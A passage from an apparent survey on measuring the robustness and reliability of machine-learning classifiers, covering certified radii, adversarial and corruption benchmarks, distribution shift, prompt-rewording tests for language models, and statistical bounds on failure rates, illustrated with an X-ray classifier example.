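Another metric is the smallest successful change, which *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) calls pointwise robustness. It does not require choosing ε in advance. For the perfect classifier with its boundary at 0.3, the smallest change that alters the answer at 0.5 is 0.2. An attack that finds an adversarial example at 0.24 shows only that the smallest successful change is no larger than 0.26. A better attack might get closer to 0.2, so this metric also overstates robustness when the attack is weak.

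### Scores from proofs

A certificate works from the other side. It is a radius around an input within which a proof guarantees that the answer stays the same. One way to obtain it is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. For the L2 norm, Brau and colleagues give

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2)

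If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L is 1, the certified radius is 1.4 / 1.41, or about 0.99. If L is 10, the radius is about 0.1. The easy way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers, but for an ordinary network this usually gives a bound so large that the certificate is useless. Researchers therefore design networks to have a small L and train them to keep the top two scores far apart.

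A guarantee can also come from a complete verifier, which either proves that an input is ε-robust or produces a counterexample. For common networks this problem is NP-complete, so the running time of known exact methods can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Certificates from Lipschitz constants take much less computation, but they have not yet worked well for the design behind today's language models, because its core mechanism, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no network of this design with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks.

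Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certificate covers ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy on the test set. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 images, an attack breaks 300 of those 800, and certificates cover 350 of the remaining 500. The true robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%. If a later attack breaks another 60 images, the upper bound falls to 44%, but no attack within the same norm and size can lower the 35% bound.

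A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If the classifier misses a case of pneumonia, a certificate means only that it will also miss it on every nearby image. Certified robust accuracy counts a certified answer only if it is also correct, which requires a test set with known labels. A hospital can't make that check when it receives a certificate with a new patient's result, because the correct diagnosis isn't yet known.

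### Why scores need their settings

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, each scaled between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every number change by up to about 0.031. If all of them change by that much, the L2 distance is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7, which is more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that many papers use. But an L2 limit of 0.5 lets a single number change by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so no formula converts one score into the other.

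*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the leading results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. The listed models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Test set | Norm and size | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% |
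| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% |

The 12-point gap between the two CIFAR-10 results doesn't show that the L2 leader is the better model, because Bunzel considers the L2 limit a weaker threat. The ImageNet leader was tested against changes only half as large as those used for the CIFAR-100 leader, on different images and with more categories. A claim of "75% robust accuracy" is meaningless without the dataset and the type and size of the allowed change. The CIFAR-10 leader under L∞ also correctly classifies only 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, which matters to a user who expects few attacks.

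Results at different perturbation sizes can't be converted into each other either, even under the same norm. Robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the size ε grows. If classifier A scores 70% at 4/255 and classifier B scores 60% at 8/255, then B scores at least 60% at 4/255, but A could score anything from 0% to 70% at 8/255. A buyer couldn't tell from these two scores which classifier to choose.

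A real attacker isn't limited to the norm a paper tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) took the worst result over several norms for ten models and found an average gap of 23.5 points. Rotating an X-ray by a few degrees can change thousands of pixels by large amounts without changing the diagnosis, so a model with an excellent L∞ score may still fail on the rotated image. The next section covers tests with natural changes like this.

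### A theorem about fixed distances

The scores above concern particular test images. Anyone who relies on a classifier would like more, namely that its answers are robust on every input it might meet. Hornischer proves that this is impossible in a broad range of cases. The simplest version of the theorem has three premises:

1. Two inputs are similar if the distance between them is below a fixed ε, which is the same everywhere.
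2. A behaviour is trustworthy only if, whenever the model shows it on an input, the model also shows it on all similar inputs.
3. Realistic inputs are connected, so a person could turn any realistic image into any other by continuous changes, with a realistic image at every point along the way.

It follows that the model shows a trustworthy behaviour on every realistic input or on none.

The number-line example, with ε = 0.15, illustrates the proof. Suppose the classifier gives the trustworthy answer "positive" at 0.5. By the second premise, it also answers "positive" at 0.4, which is less than 0.15 away. Repeating the step extends the answer to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and in the other direction to 1. The classifier must therefore answer "positive" everywhere. The perfect classifier changes its answer at 0.3, so its answers are not trustworthy. The same argument works for images because, by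 the third premise, a chain of small steps connects any two of them.

Hornischer's main theorem doesn't require connected inputs or a fixed meaning of "similar". It uses four principles. The first, factivity, is that if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour. The second is that trustworthy behaviour is robust. The third, countermodels, is that if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent. For example, if "7" is a trustworthy answer that the model doesn't always give, there should be some image, such as a clear 2, that the model robustly does not call a 7. The fourth, Moore-closure, is about tricks, which are moves from an input without the behaviour to a similar input with it. If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to tricks that produce it.

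These principles rule out boundaries. Suppose the model does not answer "7" on some input but could be tricked into doing so by a similar input that does get the answer "7". Resistance to that trick is a trustworthy behaviour that is absent on this input, so by the countermodels principle it is robustly absent on some input. On that input and all similar ones, the model does not answer "7" but could be tricked into doing so. This is a contradiction, because the trick requires a similar input that gets the answer "7". The supposition is therefore false, and every input similar to one that gets the answer "7" also gets that answer.

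### Which premise to give up

The third premise, that realistic inputs are connected, is false for some tasks. If the positive and negative cases form two clusters with a gap wider than ε between them, a classifier can give a different answer in each cluster and still be robust everywhere. Hornischer accepts this but points out that many tasks have no such gap. Detecting pneumonia is probably one of them, since cases range from very slight to severe.

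Another option is to drop the fixed distance and require only that each input has some distance, however small, within which the behaviour holds. In the number-line example, a "positive" answer then has a margin of 0.2 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.31, and both count as robust. This avoids the theorem because the countermodels principle no longer holds. Hornischer objects that this requirement is too weak. A typical network's score changes continuously with the pixels, so if the network answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above 0.9, every such answer has some margin. The network would count as robust however badly it was trained, and the margin could be smaller than a computer can represent.

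In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) keep the variable distance but replace distance between pixels with closeness as judged by people. People would label the training images in more detail, separating clear stop signs from borderline ones, and the set of neighbourhoods would come from those labels. This answers the objection in principle, since a neighbourhood would have to contain what people regard as small changes. They leave a formal account of a "slight difference" for future work, so their proposal can't yet be computed for a real classifier.

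The second premise seems the best one to weaken. Wang and colleagues describe a practical way to do this, proposed by Leino and others, in which the classifier may decline to answer. Two inputs within ε of each other must never get conflicting answers, but one may get no answer. With the boundary at 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the classifier could decline from 0.25 to 0.35. Any "positive" input is then more than 0.1 away from any "negative" one. A hospital could send the inputs in between to a radiologist, though this would add some work.

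Robust accuracy weakens the same premise in a different way, because it measures the share of inputs on which the answer is robust and doesn't require robustness on all of them. The theorem rules out a perfect score over all connected inputs but sets no minimum on how many must fail. If only one X-ray in a thousand lies within ε of the true boundary, a score of 99.9% is still possible. The leading scores of 45% to 87% are so far from perfect that the theorem is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall.

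### Probabilistic robustness

A further option is to weaken the requirement on each input, so that the answer must hold on most similar inputs and not on all of them. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews this approach. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier f at an input x is

PR(x, ε) = probability that f(x′) = f(x)

where x′ is a random input within ε of x. The researcher has to choose how the random changes arise, for example with all changes equally likely or with small ones more likely than large ones. Averaging PR over the inputs that the model meets gives a score for the whole model.

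In the number-line example with the input at 0.5, ε = 0.4 and all changes equally likely, x′ falls anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The perfect classifier answers "positive" from 0.3 to 0.9, so its PR is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. The classifier that always says "negative" has a PR of 100%. As with attacks, the ranking reverses if each answer is compared with the correct answer for the altered input. The perfect classifier is then right on 100% of nearby inputs and the constant one on 25%. The formula measures the share of nearby inputs classified correctly only if the original answer is right and the changes don't alter the correct answer.

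Hornischer considers a version of this idea a promising middle way, in which a behaviour is robust at an input if its probability on similar inputs exceeds a threshold such as 70%. The chain argument then fails, because a robust "positive" at one input no longer guarantees a "positive" at each of its neighbours. But with ε = 0.1, the perfect classifier's PR at 0.31 is only 55%, because almost half of the nearby numbers lie below the boundary, so it would fail again if every trustworthy answer had to reach 70%. Someone who adopts the probabilistic definition must still accept that some inputs fall below the threshold, or let the classifier decline to answer there.

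The main advantage of probabilistic robustness is practical. Zhao argues that keeping the risk of failure below an acceptable level is enough in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to cause an error. Noise from a camera sensor, for example, isn't chosen to cause errors. If one in a million noisy images causes an error, the user of a photo-sorting program will probably never notice.

An attacker searches for changes that alter the answer, so a high PR offers little protection. If 99.99% of the changes within ε leave the answer alone, a random change succeeds once in 10,000 tries, but an attack that follows the gradient may find one of the exceptions in a few dozen steps, and the attacker can reuse it. Testing with random changes can therefore be misleading. In tests by Casadio and colleagues, 100% of randomly altered inputs met the requirement for standard robustness, but on networks with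 ordinary training, they could use Marabou to prove that property for at most 0.5% of the images, so they left the random tests out of their detailed comparison.

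## Robustness to natural changes in the input

Tests of natural changes, such as the blur from a badly focused camera, usually average a model's performance over many ordinary changes, whereas tests of attacks look for the worst one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a classifier's corruption robustness as

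average over corruptions c of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

where c(x) is the damaged image and y is the right answer. Each corruption counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the real world.

### Image corruptions

To estimate this, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They used software to corrupt each photograph in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog, snow and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. Researchers who want a fair score may not train on these corruptions, but they may train on other distortions.

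Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, for example, while extra brightness rarely does. To put them on one scale, the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [sum over s of E(s, c)] / [sum over s of E_AlexNet(s, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

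Relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − E(clean))] / [sum over s of (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean))]

Averaging this over the corruptions gives the relative mCE. The two measures can rank networks differently. AlexNet is wrong on 43.5% of clean images, and ResNet-50, a later network, on 23.9%. Suppose blur raises these errors to 80% and 62%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 62 / 80, or about 78%, a clear improvement on AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is (62 − 23.9) / (80 − 43.5), or 104%, because blur raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's.

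In 2019, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had barely changed since AlexNet and had, if anything, declined. Newer networks made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

The mCE also departs from the definition it is supposed to estimate, because it weights all 15 corruptions equally regardless of how often they occur. A hospital would get a more useful number by dropping snow and frost and weighting the other corruptions by how often its own machines produce them.

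A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures whether answers stay the same, as the Oslo team's work did. It uses short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes, so it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps, so if the answer changes three times, the flip probability is 3/30, or 10%.

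### Where these tests stand now

ImageNet-C tested unfamiliar conditions because the networks of 2019 had been trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Many current models are trained on enormous collections of web images, including many blurry, noisy and heavily compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found web images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions by searching for the corruptions' names. A high ImageNet-C score today may therefore reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar damage.

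Li and colleagues responded with six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The images were sorted into 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat". A large web-trained model classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly, but only 24.6% of those with stickers. Training on the distortions raised accuracy on the images with stickers to 67.4%, so most of them still contained enough information to classify.

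They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best model did far better than the best person on three of the distortions, including stickers, and their scores were close on the other three. The people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each image, which probably lowered their scores. Still, a few years earlier people had easily beaten models on damaged images.

Scores on other old tests have risen too. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image model that learns without human labels, compared models on this set, and the best classified 89.0% of the photographs correctly. Old ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A scores are now mostly of historical interest, and new ones need a note on the model's training data.

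Researchers have since extended corruption tests to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) includes tasks that depend heavily on the image and others that depend more on reasoning, partly to find out when a model relies on the wording of the question instead of the image. If a model answers "yellow" whenever a question mentions a banana, blurring the picture won't change its answer, so the stability of that answer doesn't measure how well the model sees.

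*BRUCE* (2026) damages the images in science questions and finds that models that do well on clean images do not always do well on damaged ones. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored zero on the clean version of a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions. *BRUCE* suggests that the questions were too hard, but guessing would normally earn more than zero, so a problem with the format of the answers seems at least as likely. In either case, the model's accuracy cannot fall below zero, so any measure based on the drop in accuracy would make it look perfectly robust.

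### New photographs, cameras and hospitals

Software-made damage is easy to reproduce, but many changes that occur in practice, such as a move to a new hospital, are not. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied such changes with unmodified photographs. One test set, ImageNetV2, contains new images collected by following the process for ImageNet's original test images as closely as possible. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in varied scenes. The team tested 204 models in 213 conditions, some of which used software-made damage.

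It isn't obvious how to score the results. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 95% at the hospital that supplied the training data to 76% at a new one, while model B's falls from 80% to 72%. Model A loses more accuracy than model B but is still more accurate at the new hospital.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the new hospital | 76% | 72% | A |
| Drop | 19 points | 8 points | B |
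| Share of accuracy kept | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |
| Distance from expectation, if models usually lose 15 points | 4 points below | 7 points above | B |

Each row could support the claim "our model is more robust". The corruption measures also rank A and B differently. If the hospital counts as a single corruption, A has the lower corruption error, because it is wrong on 24% of patients and B is wrong on 28%, but B has the lower relative corruption error.

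The last row is a simple version of what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. They noticed that a model's accuracy on the standard test predicted its accuracy on the new photographs very well, almost perfectly for ImageNetV2. They therefore asked how far a model lies above or below this trend:

effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy after the shift, and β gives the accuracy after the shift expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. A model with no special robustness scores zero.

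In their work, β is a curve fitted to the results of 78 ordinary models, on a scale based on the odds of being right, so the expected loss depends on the starting accuracy. Model A's odds at the first hospital are 19 to 1, and B's are 4 to 1. If the move to the new hospital usually divides the odds by 3, the expected accuracies are about 86% for A and 57% for B. That puts A 10 points below expectation and B 15 above, a much wider gap than with a constant 15-point loss. Effective robustness therefore depends on which models researchers use to fit the curve, and a figure from 2020 may be lower when recalculated with a curve fitted to newer models.

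Most of the robustness techniques in the 2020 study helped little or not at all on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but its gains on new photographs were small, at 1 to 2 points for the best of the more accurate models. Later models did better. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes the high effective robustness of CLIP, a model that learns from images with captions. It also cites earlier work in which randomly removing training images changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. This is some evidence that effective robustness measures something separate from accuracy.

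Taori and colleagues warn that a technique could raise effective robustness while making the model worse. They therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the accuracy after the shift with the technique minus the accuracy without it. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for ResNet-50 networks, that training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points. The networks with this training started with lower accuracy, and although they lost less than expected, they still ended up less accurate than those without it.

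A hospital testing two products can easily measure their accuracy and how far it falls below the vendor's figures, but it has no collection of ordinary models from which to fit β. It also needs to know how hard its cases are. Taori and colleagues used test sets whose labels people had thoroughly checked, so that an ideal model would have no substantial drop. If the hospital has more borderline cases of pneumonia than the vendor's test data, even an excellent radiologist might do worse, and some of the drop would come from the harder cases rather than the model.

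### Does accuracy after a change measure robustness?

Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, object to measuring robustness with accuracy, arguing that the practice treats robustness as ordinary generalization and lacks a theoretical justification. Model A's 76% at the new hospital, for example, depends partly on how accurate A was to begin with. Subtracting the starting accuracy helps, but answers that change from wrong to right can still offset those that change from right to wrong, as they partly did in the blur example from the first section.

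Their alternative is posterior agreement. A posterior, in this use, is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers once it has the data. The method compares the posteriors on the original data with those on the changed data, and it gives a high score when both put most of their weight on the same answers. In its simplest form, for one X-ray before and after a change, the calculation is

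agreement = sum over answers j of P(j, before) × P(j, after)

Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 90% before the change. If it still gives 90% afterwards, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the probability drops to 60%, the agreement is 0.58, even though the model still answers "pneumonia" and so its accuracy is the same. If it drops to 10%, the agreement is 0.18.

Carvalho and colleagues tested their metric on adversarial attacks and on data from new domains, and they report that it distinguished between models better than accuracy-based measures did. The metric also doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a hospital could use it on the first day with a new machine, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis.

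One objection to posterior agreement is that users care about performance. Like the other measures of stability, it gives a high score to a classifier that returns the same answer for every patient. For example, a classifier that is always 99% sure of "no pneumonia" scores 0.98.

The reply also holds for models A and B. A is more accurate at both hospitals, so it is at least 4 points better for any mixture of their patients. B's smaller drop would matter only if the hospital expected a bigger change than the one in the test. If each model kept losing accuracy at its own rate, B would overtake A once the change was about 1.4 times as large as the one tested. Carvalho and colleagues are right that accuracy after a change is not the same as stability, but most buyers should still look at accuracy first. Stability is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a technique works, or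 to a hospital that expects conditions its test didn't cover.

### Under-represented groups

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on one group of patients, even if the hospital and its machines stay the same. Suppose a test set has 900 adults and 100 children. Classifier C is right on 92% of the adults and 60% of the children, for 88.8% overall. Classifier D is right on 86% of the adults and 82% of the children, for 85.6% overall. C has the higher overall accuracy, but it does little better than chance on children.

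Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure for this problem:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of the probability that f(x) = y for inputs x in g

C scores 60% and D scores 82%. Because this measure takes the lowest accuracy of any group, it is closer than an average to Freiesleben and Grote's requirement that stability hold for every change in the domain. But it reports only that level of accuracy, not how much worse the model does on one group than on another.

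Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups the researchers define. D's accuracy is 82% for children overall, but it could be much lower for children on the portable machine, and researchers can check this only if the records include both age and machine. Dividing patients into smaller groups makes each group's score noisier, so the lowest score is more likely to be low partly by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and the test has 50 patients per group, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be around 71%. A report of worst-group accuracy should therefore give the size of the worst group.

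A low score may also mean that the group's cases are harder for everyone. If radiologists agree with each other less often about children's X-rays, even a perfect classifier would disagree with some of the labels. Comparing the classifier with a radiologist on the same group would help tell these explanations apart.

### Reworded prompts

A language model's input is a prompt, the text that a user or program gives it. People phrase the same request in many ways, and the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* reports that small changes in wording can drastically change the quality or correctness of an answer. Researchers test for this by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing sentences, inserting or deleting words, or reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. Other tests add typing or speech-recognition errors.

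The same test can produce several scores. Suppose a model answers 100 medical exam questions, each worded four ways, and gets 82, 80, 79 or 71 right depending on the wording.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over wordings | 78% |
| Worst wording | 71% |
| Gap between best and worst wording | 11 points |
| Questions answered correctly in all four wordings | At most 71%, and possibly far less |

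The last score is the strictest of the four and the closest to robust accuracy. If it is 60%, then 40 of the 100 questions have at least one wording that leads to a wrong answer. It can be much lower than the other scores because the model may fail on different questions in each wording. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so a careful test repeats the original wording to measure how much the answers vary without rewording. Some tests of agents also reword the agents' instructions.

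All these scores assume that the different wordings mean the same thing. Reordering a question's options normally preserves its meaning, unless one option is "none of the above". Paraphrasing can change the meaning, so researchers may ask people or another language model to compare the two versions, or compute a similarity score and keep the pairs above a threshold. Using a language model or a similarity score is practical for thousands of prompts, but both methods can miss small differences that matter.

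Many people would call "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" and "Should I take ibuprofen with this?" paraphrases, but a pharmacist could correctly answer yes to the first and no to the second. If 5% of the pairs in a test differ like this, an ideal model will be marked inconsistent on up to 5% of all pairs. A reported inconsistency of 6% would then be hard to interpret, while one of 40% would still indicate a real problem. In a specialised field, specialists should probably judge whether the pairs are paraphrases.

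### Whether the changes are plausible

A rewording can keep its meaning and still be something no user would write. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, examined how often this happens in medical tests. They searched for studies from January 2023 to September 2025 that tested the robustness of language models in medicine and reported results, excluding those that only had a model summarise information. They found 9,440 records, or 5,331 without duplicates, read 75 articles in full and included 33.

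Two physicians independently judged whether each test was designed to resemble a real clinical situation. They counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician could ask the question in routine work to support a decision. A question could contain wrong information and still count, since real notes and patients' memories contain errors. The physicians settled disagreements by discussion or, if that failed, by asking a third specialist.

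| Judgement | Studies |
|---|---|
| Plausible | 11 |
| Mixed | 3 |
| Not plausible: intent to mislead the model | 15 |
| Not plausible: format or procedure that no clinic uses | 3 |
| Not plausible: swapped a basic attribute of the patient | 1 |

The largest group included tests that asked a model to explain why a wrong answer was right, or that hid instructions inside a medical image. One of the tests with an unrealistic format replaced medical terms with a placeholder, where a real note would say "unknown" or "not documented". Even among the 19 studies that reported involving experts, only 8 were plausible.

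Some of the physicians' judgements are debatable. They rated a study by Safrai on whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice as implausible, although small talk is common in clinics. They also rejected the test that swapped a patient's gender, because a patient's gender doesn't normally change from one sentence to the next. But that swap is a good way to test whether a model gives women and men with the same symptoms different advice. Freiesleben and Grote's causal definition covers such changes even if nobody makes them in practice.

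Chang and colleagues consider implausible tests essential for finding technical weaknesses, but argue that they can't show how a model will perform in routine use, when clinicians have little reason to deceive it. Li and colleagues made their image distortions unrealistic on purpose, because realistic ones were no longer new to the models. A test of how a model handles unfamiliar input may have to be artificial, but a hospital that wants to predict its own error rate needs to test the model on the mistakes, gaps and odd phrasings that its staff produce.

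## Reliability as a low rate of failure in use

A hospital that asks how often a classifier will be wrong about its own patients is asking about reliability in roughly the engineering sense. The IEC defines reliability as the probability that something will work for a given period under given conditions. Deep-learning papers usually report only the probability, measured as accuracy on a test set.

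### Accuracy on data like the training data

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, begins with the statistical sense of the word, in which a model is reliable if it predicts accurately on examples from the same distribution as its training data. Accuracy here means the probability of being right about a new example from that distribution. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but the share of right answers on a test set is an unbiased estimate of it. If the true accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 1,000 test images will be within about 2 points of it in 95% of tests.

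This guarantee holds only if the test images were not used to choose the model. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and publishes whichever does best on the same 1,000 images. If the versions make unrelated errors, the winner will typically score close to 92%. Grote and colleagues conclude that a team can use a test set only once. Accuracy on the training data can't replace a test on new data, because a deep network can fit pure noise very well and then fail on new examples.

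Even a well-run test can miss problems that arise in use. The data distribution may change, as it did with the later variants of COVID-19. The model itself may change the distribution, for example when an epidemic forecast persuades a government to extend a lockdown. A doctor also weighs the model's answer against other evidence, so a more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions. Grote and colleagues would ideally use randomised trials to test whether a model improves decisions, though they note that such trials are harder to run well for models than for drugs.

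### Failure on demand

Engineers have a measure for systems that wait until something calls on them, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails the next time it has to act. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, adapt it to classifiers by treating each input as a demand and each wrong answer as a failure. Their failure rate is

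λ = sum over inputs x of Op(x) × (1 if the classifier is wrong about x, 0 if it is right)

Op is the operational profile, the probability of each input in actual use. In a longer paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, the same group (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) interprets λ as the share of failures in an endless series of independent inputs. If a test set matches the profile, its error rate estimates λ.

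The number of inputs measures the period of use. The chance of no failures in n independent inputs is (1 − λ)^n. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy has a 90% chance of reading 100 X-rays without an error, but only a 37% chance of reading 1,000 without one. A department that takes 1,000 X-rays a week can therefore expect at least one error in most weeks. A missed pneumonia and a false alarm count equally toward the failure rate, because severity is a matter of safety.

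Some engineers use "reliability" in a different sense, to mean whether a network keeps working when the chip it runs on develops a fault. Radiation or ageing can flip a bit in memory or leave it stuck. In the common 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. Researchers in this area take the network's accuracy as given and study how much a fault disturbs its work. Bolchini, Cassano and Miele (2024), in *Resilience of deep learning applications*, reviewed 85 papers on hardware faults. They call the property resilience and avoid "reliability" because in AI "reliability" often means the ability to produce correct results.

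### The cell method

Nobody can compute λ directly, because nobody knows every input that a classifier gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues estimate it by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells:

1. Make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. The team chooses the size by measuring how close together examples with different labels come in the existing data.
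2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. A standard technique places a smooth bump on every recorded input and adds up the bumps. These inputs don't need labels.
3. Decide the right answer for each cell. A cell with labelled examples takes their label, and an empty cell takes the answer that the classifier gives most often there. If a cell contains conflicting labels, the method counts the classifier as always wrong in it.
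4. Test the classifier on random inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
5. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate and add up the products.

Three very coarse cells are enough to show the arithmetic. The X-ray classifier from earlier sections was wrong on 20% of sharp images, 25% of blurred images and 38% of images from the portable machine. Suppose an outpatient clinic and an emergency department both use the classifier.

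| Cell | Error rate | Clinic: share of images | Product | Emergency: share of images | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, fixed machine | 20% | 70% | 14.0% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Blurred, fixed machine | 25% | 20% | 5.0% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Portable machine | 38% | 10% | 3.8% | 50% | 19.0% |
| Failure rate | | | 22.8% | | 30.0% |

The classifier fails almost a third more often in the emergency department than in the clinic, although its error rate in each cell is the same in both. Which product is better can also depend on the profile. A rival that is wrong on 26% of images of every kind would fail more often than this classifier in the clinic but less often in the emergency department.

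Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on a problem from Siemens Mobility in which each input is a point in a square. With 62,500 cells, they estimated a failure rate of 0.49%, compared with 0.30% from a plain average over the cells. The profile raised the estimate because most errors occurred near the boundary between the two categories, where inputs were also most common.

The error rate on the ordinary test set was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness. But their method assumes that the data come from the operational profile, in which case both figures estimate the same quantity. Chance may explain some of the gap. The rule for empty cells may also contribute. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the rule counts its wrong answer as correct and gives the cell a perfect score.

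The uncertainty they report also looks too small. Their 97.5% confidence upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula gives this bound only if the figures they list as variances are really standard deviations. If the figures are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images are much harder, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Dividing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 250 steps would produce more than 10^7000 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to 16 numbers, and tested only the 23,000 most frequent cells. At almost 7 seconds per cell, that is about 43 hours of computing. They estimated a failure rate of 23.4%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test set, and gave no upper bound. The estimate is higher here because the network often failed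 on slightly altered images. Whether it would fail as often in use depends on whether real cameras produce such alterations.

### What clean trials can establish

A more direct approach is to run the classifier on a random sample of inputs from actual use and count the failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

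(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is 3%. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so even a perfect score would support only a claim of at most 3 failures in 10,000.

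A classifier with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 inputs has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail about once in 2.8 million inputs. A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need roughly 474,000 trials to make the same claim. If the team retrains the classifier to remove the fault, the earlier results apply only to the old version.

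The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of the same road sign are closer to one trial than to 300. And someone has to know the right answer for each trial. Labelling 300,000 X-rays would take radiologists a very long time, and they make mistakes far more often than once in 100,000 images, so many of the apparent failures would be errors in the labels.

Statisticians need fewer trials if they already have good evidence about the system. Zhao and colleagues say such evidence is hard to get for deep learning. Their cell method is appealing partly because it creates many test inputs around each labelled example without requiring more labels.

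### Test miles for self-driving cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, with each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

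| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

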